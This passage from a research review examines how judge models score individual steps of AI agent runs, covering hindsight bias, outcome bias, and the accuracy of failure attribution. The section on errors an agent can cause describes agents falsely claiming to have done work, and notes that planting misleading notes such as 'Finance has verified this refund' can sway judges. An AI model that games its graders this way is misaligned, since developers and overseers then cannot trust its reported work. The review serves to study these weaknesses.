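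Asking the success question with the whole run visible gave the worst result on ALFWorld, below outcome-only training. On WebShop, it beat outcome-only training by 11.5 points and was slightly ahead of both prefix conditions. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps a judge can tell when a purchase nearly matched the request, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't capture.

Scoring was cheap. Each training run included about 19,200 attempts at tasks, and Jev's scores for all of them cost between $22 and $30.

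### How firm the comparison is

The ALFWorld test has only 140 tasks, so the 3.9-point lead over the best prefix condition amounts to five or six tasks. Each condition also appears to rest on a single training run, since the reported variation covers only repeated tests of the finished model. Retraining could plausibly change the result by as much as that lead. The 13.6-point difference on ALFWorld between the two questions, both asked with the whole run visible, is more convincing.

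The outcome-only figures are even less certain. Liu and colleagues didn't train that baseline themselves but took the figures from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced GiGPO. Other groups trained it and got different results on ALFWorld. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 75.8%, and Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report 66.3% in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*. The success question's 69.3% falls between these two results, so it's unclear whether asking the wrong question did harm or just didn't help.

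The step limits may differ too. Liu and colleagues allowed 30 actions per ALFWorld run. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) allows 50 and reports generally following GiGPO's settings. If the borrowed baseline also had a limit of 50, the comparison understates how much the judge helped.

Individual steps can also get credit without a judge, as they do in GiGPO. With the 1.5B model, GiGPO reached 86.7% on ALFWorld, above the 82.9% with Jev, but at most 67.4% on WebShop, below Jev's 71.4%. With the 7B model, GiGPO's best results were higher than Jev's in both environments. However, GiGPO needs several runs that pass through the same state, and records of real work rarely contain them. The formula with Jev's scores would still rank the steps of a single run against each other, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

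### Later and related tests

Fan and colleagues used the same judge in the same two environments, with up to 50 steps per ALFWorld run. They gave Jev the whole run and asked it whether each step made progress. Averaged over three training runs, success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld, from 63.7% to 92.9% in ALFWorld rooms that the agent hadn't trained in, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. The ALFWorld gains are much larger than the variation between training runs, and the results are good evidence that contribution scores given after the run can improve training.

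This result doesn't show that the later steps were what helped, because there was no prefix condition, in which Jev would see only the earlier steps. The original ALFWorld question told Jev to consider everything earlier in the run, although the later steps were also visible. Fan and colleagues then reworded the question to direct Jev to what happened next. Partway through training, success with the new wording was 72.9% in familiar rooms, up from 72.1% with the original wording, and 77.1% in new rooms, down from 82.9%. With only one training run for each wording, these figures don't show a clear gain from the change.

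Their work also exposed a problem with centering. An untrained agent on WebShop mostly buys the wrong products, so its purchases get low scores while its searches get high ones. When Fan and colleagues compared every step with the group's average, the agent learned to avoid buying, and purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 runs within three training updates. They solved this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases. Liu and colleagues centered on the plain average and their agent still improved on WebShop, possibly because they didn't also divide the scores by the standard deviation, since dividing can magnify small differences.

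*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast when agents judged themselves. Asking an agent to estimate its progress during a WebShop task lowered success from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. Showing the agents example runs with progress estimates written after the outcome was known raised success to 59.6% and 47.3%. The same examples with random numbers in place of the estimates gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so the estimates themselves added about two percentage points.

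In training, Ma and colleagues reward the change in estimated progress from one step to the next. This is another way to keep hindsight useful, because the agent's progress differs at each step even when the outcome is known, while the answer to "Will it succeed?" stays the same.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a study of fault detection, also varied what the judge sees and what it has to do. Mohammadi planted errors in correct runs of a simulated support desk, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Many of these errors left the final reply to the customer unchanged, and a 14B model that saw only the request and the reply couldn't detect them, whatever its instructions. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, it flagged 69% of these errors. When it had to check each step, it flagged all of them. It flagged none of the corresponding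 correct runs in either case.

### Helping and choosing well

Even the contribution question has several versions. *TrajEvolve* (2026) asks whether each step was necessary for completing the task. By that standard, putting the cold mug away was unnecessary, and so was taking it out again, although the agent had to take it out once it had made the mistake. *DENSE* (2026) tells its judge to consider whether later events undid a reasonable-looking action or made it redundant. This could penalize an agent for a sensible decision that turned out badly, whereas Liu and colleagues' question is meant to keep later failure from counting against useful progress.

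None of these versions separates an action that helped from one that was a good choice. When a support agent guesses an account code and finance approves the refund, the guess did help. If a judge scores each of the 270 lucky guesses in the refund example at 1 and each of the 630 failed ones at 0, and scores the finance forms the same way, the average score is 0.36. Every lucky guess then has a centered score of +0.64, the same as under outcome-only training. Asking about contribution lets a judge distinguish the steps within a run, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck from any step's score.

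ALFWorld and WebShop hardly test this, because an action in the same situation nearly always has the same result. Neither simulates people whose responses vary, such as a finance department that sometimes approves a bad request or customers who change their minds. Runs in the study by Liu and colleagues also had at most 30 actions, fewer than many real tasks need.

Liu and colleagues also hid the success labels from the judge and replaced WebShop's final purchase page with a neutral message. The judge could often infer the result from the run, but the study didn't test the effect of telling it the result, which can itself bias a judge. Fan and colleagues did tell Jev how each run ended. Early in one ALFWorld training run, the outcome explained only 7% of the variation in Jev's scores, while the kind of step explained 39%. That is reassuring for household tasks, where it is usually clear whether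 a step achieved anything, but less so for work in which a bad decision can look good because it turned out well.

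## Hindsight bias and outcome bias in people and language models

How a run ended is some evidence of how good the agent's decisions were, because bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do. But knowing the result can also distort a judge's view of the earlier steps. Hindsight bias makes the result look more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision look better or worse because of how it turned out, even when the judge knows the exact odds.

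### When an outcome is evidence

Courts often have to decide whether an outcome should count as evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay on American law, discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, a case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The driver turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeals judges held that this was irrelevant because the officer didn't know it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether the officer's account was credible.

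The essay's own rule is that an outcome is relevant to the extent that one side's version of events would produce it more often than the other side's. For an agent's decision, Bayes' rule puts this as:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{outcome})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{outcome})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{unsound})}$$

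How much the outcome adds depends on what the judge already knows. In the refund example, finance approves 90% of forms and 30% of guessed account codes. If a judge knows these rates and can see what the agent did, it learns nothing more about the decision from finance's answer.

A judge that hasn't been given the rates can learn a little from one outcome. Suppose it starts by treating success rates of 30% and 60% as equally likely, so its estimate is 45%. One approved guess makes the higher rate twice as likely as the lower one, which should raise the estimate by five percentage points, to 50%. After all 900 guesses, with 270 approvals, the judge should be practically certain that the rate is 30%.

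An outcome is more informative when it comes with a reason. If the finance department refuses a form because the order number is wrong, the judge can go back and find a typing error it had overlooked. It should then lower the step's score, because the right number was available when the agent filled in the form.

The table applies the three ideas to a correctly completed form that finance refuses and a guessed code that finance approves.

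| What the judge does | Form filed, refund refused | Code guessed, refund approved |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the outcome as evidence | Slightly lowers its estimate of how often forms work | Slightly raises its estimate of how often guesses work |
| Shows hindsight bias | Thinks the agent should have seen the refusal coming | Thinks the approval was likely all along |
| Shows outcome bias | Calls filing the form a bad decision, despite its 90% chance of success | Calls guessing a good decision, despite its 30% chance of success and the risk of a flagged account |

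### Experiments with people

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard test of hindsight bias in 1975. Five groups of students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group wasn't told how the war ended, and each of the other four was told that a different outcome had happened. The group that wasn't told an outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while the group told that the British had won gave it about 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained.

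Later studies have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) repeated the second experiment from Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* with 890 people and found the bias again. FORRT's record for Fischhoff's paper lists this success and two failed replications, one of which, from 2025, concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), a meta-analysis of 122 studies, found a small average effect, with a correlation of 0.17, so knowing the outcome explained about 3% of the variation in people's judgments. The effect also depended on how familiar people were with the task.

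In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates rated medical decisions and gambles after learning how they had turned out. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so they had no reason to judge the decision by its result. They still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but outcomes still affected theirs.

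The first of these studies had only 20 participants, who each rated decisions with both good and bad results. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people, showed each person either good or bad results, and found outcome bias again. This design is closer to how a judge model is used, since the model normally grades a run once and isn't shown the same decision with a different result.

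### Earlier tests of language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they could plausibly pick up both biases. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. One tested how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility, and the effects were much larger in the models than in people.

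The models exaggerated several other human effects, partly because their answers varied so little. In an experiment on side effects, 82% of people thought a company chairman had intentionally harmed the environment, and 23% thought he had intentionally helped it. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, the figures were 100% and 0%. These models are several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

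*Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (Matsuura et al., 2026) found that models' judgments shifted in a way consistent with hindsight bias when the models had a patient's complete timeline. Such a shift isn't always a mistake, since a later scan can show what was wrong with the patient all along.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models on 90 everyday situations. Each model first estimated how likely an outcome was. In separate sessions, Jhang told the model that the outcome had happened, then asked it to set this aside and reconstruct its prediction. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at both a low and a high reasoning setting) gave slightly lower estimates the second time, whereas ordinary hindsight bias would have made them higher.

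The instruction to set the outcome aside lowered Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 percentage points and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting by 0.9 points, possibly by too much. All these shifts are small, and they concern how likely an event seemed, not whether someone made a good decision.

### Lessons written after good and bad luck

The most relevant experiment for agents is in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026). Some agents write lessons after each run and read them before later runs. Nakayashiki tested whether a lesson written after a chance result would lead such an agent to a worse choice next time.

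The experiment used 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that cost the same and differed only in reliability. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better one had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%, so one more success or failure could not change which tool was better.

The test had three steps:

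1. Nakayashiki wrote a script of a previous run in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool, and assigned the result. A failure was always a temporary error, such as a service being briefly unavailable.
2. A model read the run and wrote a lesson. Its instructions came from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents, which has one set of instructions for successful runs and another for failed ones.
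3. A fresh session of the same model, called the reader, received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. It then chose which tool to use first in the next run.

The memory item was the lesson, a lesson written as if the run had ended the other way, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Every reader already had the log and the previous result, so the lesson gave them no new evidence. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in total.

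When the better tool failed by chance, readers given the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% both for readers given the irrelevant fact and for readers given a lesson from a successful run. Readers given only an order to use the worse tool chose it 17.6% of the time, so a lesson drawn from bad luck had about two-thirds of the effect of a direct instruction.

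The effect required both the lesson and a reported failure. When readers received the same lesson after the better tool succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

In half of the tasks, the log also included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect, after subtracting the corresponding difference for readers with the irrelevant fact, was 4.2 percentage points in these tasks and 18.1 points in the others. The 4.2 points are clear errors, but without the statement, a reader could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still down. Much of the 11.6% therefore comes from cases where switching was questionable but not clearly wrong.

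Good luck had almost no effect. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, readers chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a slight exception, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact.

Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failed run, they require the model to work out what caused the failure and how to prevent it, which implies that the agent did something wrong. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one.

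The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, whether they had the lesson or the irrelevant fact. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects, and the other six models showed clear ones, up to 39.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether a model like Qwen writes worse lessons or follows them more readily.

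The lessons' recommendations didn't explain the differences between models. Two-thirds of Opus 5.5's lessons after a chance failure named the worse tool, but its readers never picked it. One of those lessons contained the words "One failure is expected variance". Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost always ignored the direct order to use the worse tool, yet their own lessons influenced both. A test with only planted orders would have missed the problem in these two models.

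### What carries over to step scores

Writing a lesson is much like retrospective grading by a judge that knows the result. But Nakayashiki measured what readers did next, and readers can misapply a sound lesson. In the paper's examples of lessons that misled readers, the advice was to switch tools after an error within a run. Readers applied it to their first choice of tool in a new run, a mistake that a numerical score can't cause.

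The harm from acting on a bad lesson is also easier to see than the harm from a biased score. When each tool is in the middle of its reliability range, using the worse one lowers the chance of success by about 27 percentage points. Choosing the wrong tool an extra 11.2% of the time therefore lowers the success rate on the next run by about 3 points on average. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the drop is about 9 points.

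Training, by contrast, combines scores from many runs, so some of the bias averages out. Suppose a judge gives each step its proper score plus a bonus $b$ whenever the run succeeds. On average, filing the form gets a bonus of $0.9b$ and guessing the code gets $0.3b$. The bias then favors the better action, as outcome-only training does, but the step scores no longer separate good decisions from good luck. If the developer adds the judge's scores to an advantage based on the outcome, as Liu and colleagues did, a lucky guess gets credit twice for the same approval.

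A judge that overreacts only to failures could do more harm. If it subtracts $b$ for each refusal and adds nothing for an approval, the average penalty is $0.1b$ for the form and $0.7b$ for guessing. But an agent that tells customers to contact finance themselves never gets a refusal, so it avoids the penalty. Training on these scores could teach the agent to avoid the task, unless the judge also counts the missing refund as a failure.

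The small effect of lucky successes on Nakayashiki's readers is weak evidence that judges would be affected as little, because those readers had a reliable record of hundreds of runs with each tool. A judge scoring a customer-service run often has no such record, and an approved refund may be its only evidence of whether guessing a code works.

A developer can measure a judge's outcome bias with a similar design. For example, they could take a run in which the agent guessed the code, make one copy that ends in approval and one that ends in refusal, and have the judge score the guess in each. If the judge also has the true approval rates, the two scores should match. This is a better test than checking how closely scores follow outcomes in ordinary runs, because successful runs usually contain better steps.

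### Telling the judge to disregard the outcome

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound on that basis. The second used the same neutral instructions for successful and failed runs, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change.

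The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Original instructions | Neutral instructions | With the added note | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
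| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |

The neutral instructions worked better on average, although the note worked better for Grok 4.7 and neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki didn't test the neutral wording and the permission to change nothing separately, so it's unclear which accounts for the better results. For step scores, the obvious precaution is to use the same grading prompt for successful and failed runs, and to allow the judge to find no fault in a failed run.

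None of the failures in the experiment meant that a tool had become less reliable. If a tool had permanently broken, a lesson that nothing needed to change would have been wrong. The neutral instructions might prevent useful lessons as well as superstitious ones.

Telling a model to ignore information can also backfire. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the answers with those the models gave when the description left out the person's race and gender.

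Knowing race and gender changed the answers by an average of 3.85 for GPT-4.1 and 1.34 for Qwen, measured in log-odds. When the researchers asked the models to answer as if they didn't know these facts, the gap from the answers they gave without the information grew to 9.24 and 5.46. Both models are fairly old and the study wasn't about outcomes, but the same thing could happen to a model judge told to forget that a refund was approved.

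### Hiding the outcome

It is more reliable to remove the result from the run before giving it to the judge. In a method Christian and Mazor call self-blinding, a model can send a censored prompt to a fresh copy of itself and use the copy's answer. The copy can't be biased by facts missing from its prompt, and the models mostly accepted its answer.

The models were less reliable at deciding when to ask the copy and what to leave out. When told to ignore race and gender, they consulted the copy in only 24% to 30% of cases. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of the prompts it sent, and Qwen left them in 78%. A developer who wants a blinded judge should therefore use a program to remove the result before the judge sees the run.

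Deleting the result from a record may not remove all the hindsight in it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) studied medical cases that test designers had written up after doctors knew the diagnosis. Four language models gave the right diagnosis in 25.4% of cases when given the information recorded on arrival, and in 39.7% when given a summary in the style of a typical benchmark. Removing the names of diagnoses lowered both scores but left the gap between them almost unchanged, at about 14 or 15 percentage points.

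Part of that gap exists because the records from arrival didn't include everything the patient had told the staff. But some of it could come from hindsight in the writer's choice of symptoms, which a filter for names can't remove. A summary of an agent's run has the same weakness if it is written after the result is known. Even in the original log, a judge could infer an approval from the agent's next message to the customer.

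Prefix grading removes all such clues, but it also removes the later steps that help a judge recognize useful preparation. A compromise is to end the visible record just before an event that depends on chance. In a refund run, the judge could see the agent look up the order, read the policy and guess the code, but not finance's reply or anything after it. This would work well when a run depends on one uncertain event, but if there are several, the developer would need to cut the record at several points.

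Hiding the outcome from the judge also removes legitimate evidence. If a judge wrongly treats guessing account codes as normal practice, it will keep giving guesses good scores, even though 630 of the 900 got accounts flagged. It also won't see why finance refused a form, so it may miss the wrong order number. Using the outcome as a separate training signal can make up for some of this, but if the judge's scores are the only signal, nothing will correct them.

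A developer can give the judge some of this evidence without revealing how the current run ended, by supplying totals from earlier runs. For example, if the judge is told that finance approved 270 of 900 guessed codes, it can estimate how often a guess is approved. *Lessons from Luck* suggests that current models can use such totals sensibly. Models given the log, a recent failure and an irrelevant fact chose the better tool 99.6% of the time.

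### Grading before and after the result

A developer can also collect one score before showing the judge the result and another afterwards. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) is the closest test of this idea. After finishing some work, an agent wrote down its main claims, the evidence for each, and how confident it was. It then received a complaint from the user and could consult the record before responding.

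In one test, the agent had a correct software patch and the user's complaint about it was mistaken. Without an assessment recorded before the complaint, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite broke the working code 28.4% of the time and Gemini 4.0 Argon 8.9% of the time. Neither model broke it when it had that assessment. Recording the same assessment after reading the complaint brought very little of the benefit, so the benefit depended mostly on having the assessment beforehand. Telling the agents to be more stubborn also reduced these mistakes, but it made them reject valid corrections.

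Bui's experiment doesn't show that the method would improve step scores, because the agents were assessing their own work and a complaint is more likely to be false than the result of a run. But the method is easy to adapt. The judge first scores the step, gives its reasons, and estimates the chance of success. After seeing the result, it scores the step again and has to identify any new fact that justifies a change.

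| Step | Score before | Score after | Reason for the change | Score to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the code, refund approved | 0.2 | 0.7 | The refund was approved | 0.2 |
| Files the form, refund refused by chance | 0.9 | 0.5 | The refund was refused | 0.9 |
| Files the form, refund refused for a wrong order number | 0.9 | 0.3 | The agent copied the number incorrectly | 0.3 |

The scores in this table are invented. The developer keeps the second score only when the judge points to information the agent had or could have checked at the time. A judge might make up a reason for a change it had already decided on, so a program or a second judge should confirm that the information appears in the earlier part of the record.

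This procedure roughly doubles the number of judge calls, but the developer can also use the estimates made beforehand to correct the judge. If the judge gives guessed codes a 60% chance of approval on average and finance approves only 30% of them, the judge is too optimistic about guessing. The developer can then change the judge's prompt or give the judge the real rate. This correction uses all 900 outcomes without rewarding any of the 270 lucky guesses.

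## How accurate step-by-step judges are, and what training does to them

Judges also make mistakes that don't come from knowing the result, and they make more of them on harder tasks. Deciding whether a run succeeded is the easiest task, finding the step where it went wrong is harder, and estimating how much each step changed the chance of success is the hardest. Training on step scores relies on those estimates, but most published accuracy figures are for the two easier tasks.

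### Did the run succeed?

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents, which six experts labeled as successes or failures. Where two experts labeled the same runs, they agreed 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 language-model judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. A developer who fine-tunes on the runs such a judge passes will train on those failures too. The programs that normally grade these tasks had a precision of 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the real successes. For example, one program rejected a correct answer because the agent gave it in a full sentence.

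The judges in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 516 runs involving web searches, files, databases and office software. Most labels came from human annotators or from checking programs whose results people reviewed. The study reports F1, which combines precision with the share of successful runs that the judge passes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, the highest of the judges that only read the record. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 64.5% from the record alone and 77.3% when it could also inspect the files, databases or web pages. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed every run would score 67% if half of them succeeded.

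### Which step was wrong?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The judge has to find the earliest step where the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly and all later work had been correct too. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labeling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The best method at the time identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the exact step in only 14.2%.

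Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked models for the faulty step. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 33 of the 63 short runs (52.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 11 of the 28 long ones (39.3%). With so few runs, small differences between models mean little.

Specialized methods get similar results from smaller or older models. *FALAT* (2026), which searches along the dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% on the short runs and 29.1% on the long ones. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached 47.6% and 34.5% with a 9B model that scored only 17.5% and 11.5% when prompted directly. They note that the error messages and retries after a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself, so their method passes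 some of the blame from later steps back to the earlier steps they depend on.

Two larger benchmarks use longer runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced TrajErrBench, for which three annotators labeled each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.91 on customer-service runs and 0.67 on software runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAVERSE, for which two annotators independently looked for the first mistake and a third resolved disagreements. The annotators had to judge each step by what the agent knew at the time. Their agreement on which step contained the first mistake was 0.73.

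| Runs | Steps per run | Exact step found by the best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 9 on average | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long | about 30 to 50 on average | 39.3% |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 29 on average | 52.5% |
| TrajErrBench, software | 120 on average | 17.4% |
| TRAVERSE, software | 20 to 200 | 26.8% |
| TRAVERSE, computer use | 20 to 200 | 32.3% |

People agree with each other far more often than the models agree with them, so vague labels can't be the main reason for the low scores. TrajErrBench and TRAVERSE tested older models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and current ones may do better.

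### How much did each step contribute?

A step can be wrong without affecting the outcome of the run. In 50 failed runs that Qi and colleagues examined closely, annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per run, and the agent later repaired 62% of the errors that weren't responsible for the failure. A step that looks reasonable can also do a lot of damage if it leads to a situation from which this particular agent rarely recovers.

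Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured each step's contribution directly. They took 47 failed software runs, restarted the agent many times from different points in each run, and counted how often it succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 60% of restarts from just before a step and 20% from just after it, the step lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points. In a deterministic environment, this drop is the step's advantage with the sign reversed, so it is the quantity needed for training. Measuring it took an average of 331 restarts per run.

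Four OpenAI models then read the same runs and, for each run, either named the step with the first mistake or answered "no mistake". They named a step in 162 of their 188 answers. In 66% of those 162, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall at the named step. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest fall.

Some of this is measurement noise. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, a loss of a few points is easy to miss. In simulated repeats, even the full procedure found the step with the largest loss only 28% of the time. But noise is unlikely to explain why only 4 of the 95 different steps tested had a measured loss of 20 points or more. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so a judge that has to name one step can't give a good answer.

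A judge's accuracy on whole runs is weak evidence of its accuracy on each step's contribution, because the two tasks require different knowledge. The judge can usually tell whether a run succeeded from the final state of the files or the account. To estimate a step's contribution, it has to know how this agent would have done from each point onward. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator seldom raised false alarms. Of 10 successful runs, Opus marked a mistake in none and the human in one, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in 8. But when steps that Opus and the human had labeled as mistakes were tested, the chance of success didn't fall at 9 of Opus's 12 or at 5 of the human's 10.

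The largest loss usually came early, often when the agent read something and drew the wrong conclusion. Only 6% of the steps with the largest loss were code edits, compared with 31% of the steps the judges named. The judges seem to flag a bad idea when the agent writes it into the code, which is often after the largest loss has occurred.

These results are compatible with the training gains from Jev's step scores. Shen and colleagues asked judges to find only the first mistake, and scoring every step can help on average without identifying the most damaging mistake. The gains also came from household and shopping tasks, where progress is easier to see than in a long debugging session.

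### Errors that an agent can cause

A judge's errors do the most harm in training when the agent can cause them, such as by claiming to have done work it hasn't. In an example from Lù and colleagues, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. Judges also miss omissions. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right one in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

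A judge with tools could have looked at the order history, but tools don't protect it from misleading notes. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had judges evaluate runs with and without a false note about an expert's verdict. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated and scored the run 0.99. With a note saying that an expert had found requirements unmet, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

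Across four judges and five datasets, the notes led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. When the two Claude models changed a correct verdict, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion before siding with the note. A note inside the run had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. False claims of success were less persuasive than false claims of failure on four of the five datasets. An agent could therefore still gain something by writing "Finance has verified this refund" in its own record, but these two differences limit how much.

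Earlier scores can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score fixed texts from 0 to 5. Seven of them gave lower scores on average, by up to 0.7 points, when shown a random low score presented as the result of an earlier attempt. In a test on company data with human labels, a wrong earlier label made about 10% of correct judgments wrong and prevented 48% of corrections.

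A judge that scores steps in order, with its previous scores still in the prompt, could therefore let one early error affect its scores for the rest of the run. Scoring each step in a separate call avoids this. Asking a judge for scores both before and after it sees the result may reduce outcome bias, but anchoring may also keep the judge from lowering a score when the result reveals a real mistake, such as a wrong order number.

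Writing style also affects judges' accuracy, especially that of decision models such as Jev. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight decision models on choosing the better of two answers. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Language models from 2026 were less biased. The test used answers to questions, not agent runs, but training could easily change an agent's tone.

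### Why several judges help little

Judges tend to be wrong about the same cases, so a majority vote improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, the majority of three judges that are each right 70% of the time would be right 78% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled the same model several times on the same pairs of answers and found error correlations from 0.66 to 0.97 on one dataset. The table applies the paper's formula for correlated votes to judges with 70% accuracy.

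| Number of judges | Majority's accuracy, independent errors | Majority's accuracy, correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |

Mixing different models didn't make the errors independent either. Similarly, a second judge from another developer helped only slightly in *AgentHER*, and Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models and ordinary language models made errors on the same prompts.

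Voting on which step was faulty is also difficult because judges have dozens of steps to choose from. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for 52 of 57 runs, so including both in a vote almost amounts to counting one judge twice. But GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3 all agreed on only 3 runs, so a vote among them would often produce no majority.

Disagreement between models is still useful for deciding which runs people should check. *ReCast* (2026) labeled 1,496 failed runs by the votes of three models from different developers. The models were unanimous on 766 runs, and people reviewed the 384 that had no majority label. This process would not catch a mistake that all three models made in the same way.

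### Training a judge on labeled failures

Developers can also train a judge to find faulty steps. An inexpensive way to get labels is to insert an error into a run at a known step, but the judge may learn to recognize traces of the insertion instead of the error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such a trace in 311 household runs. In all but one, the inserted error was the last step with any written reasoning from the agent. Always picking that step was therefore right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the runs, was right 58.8%.

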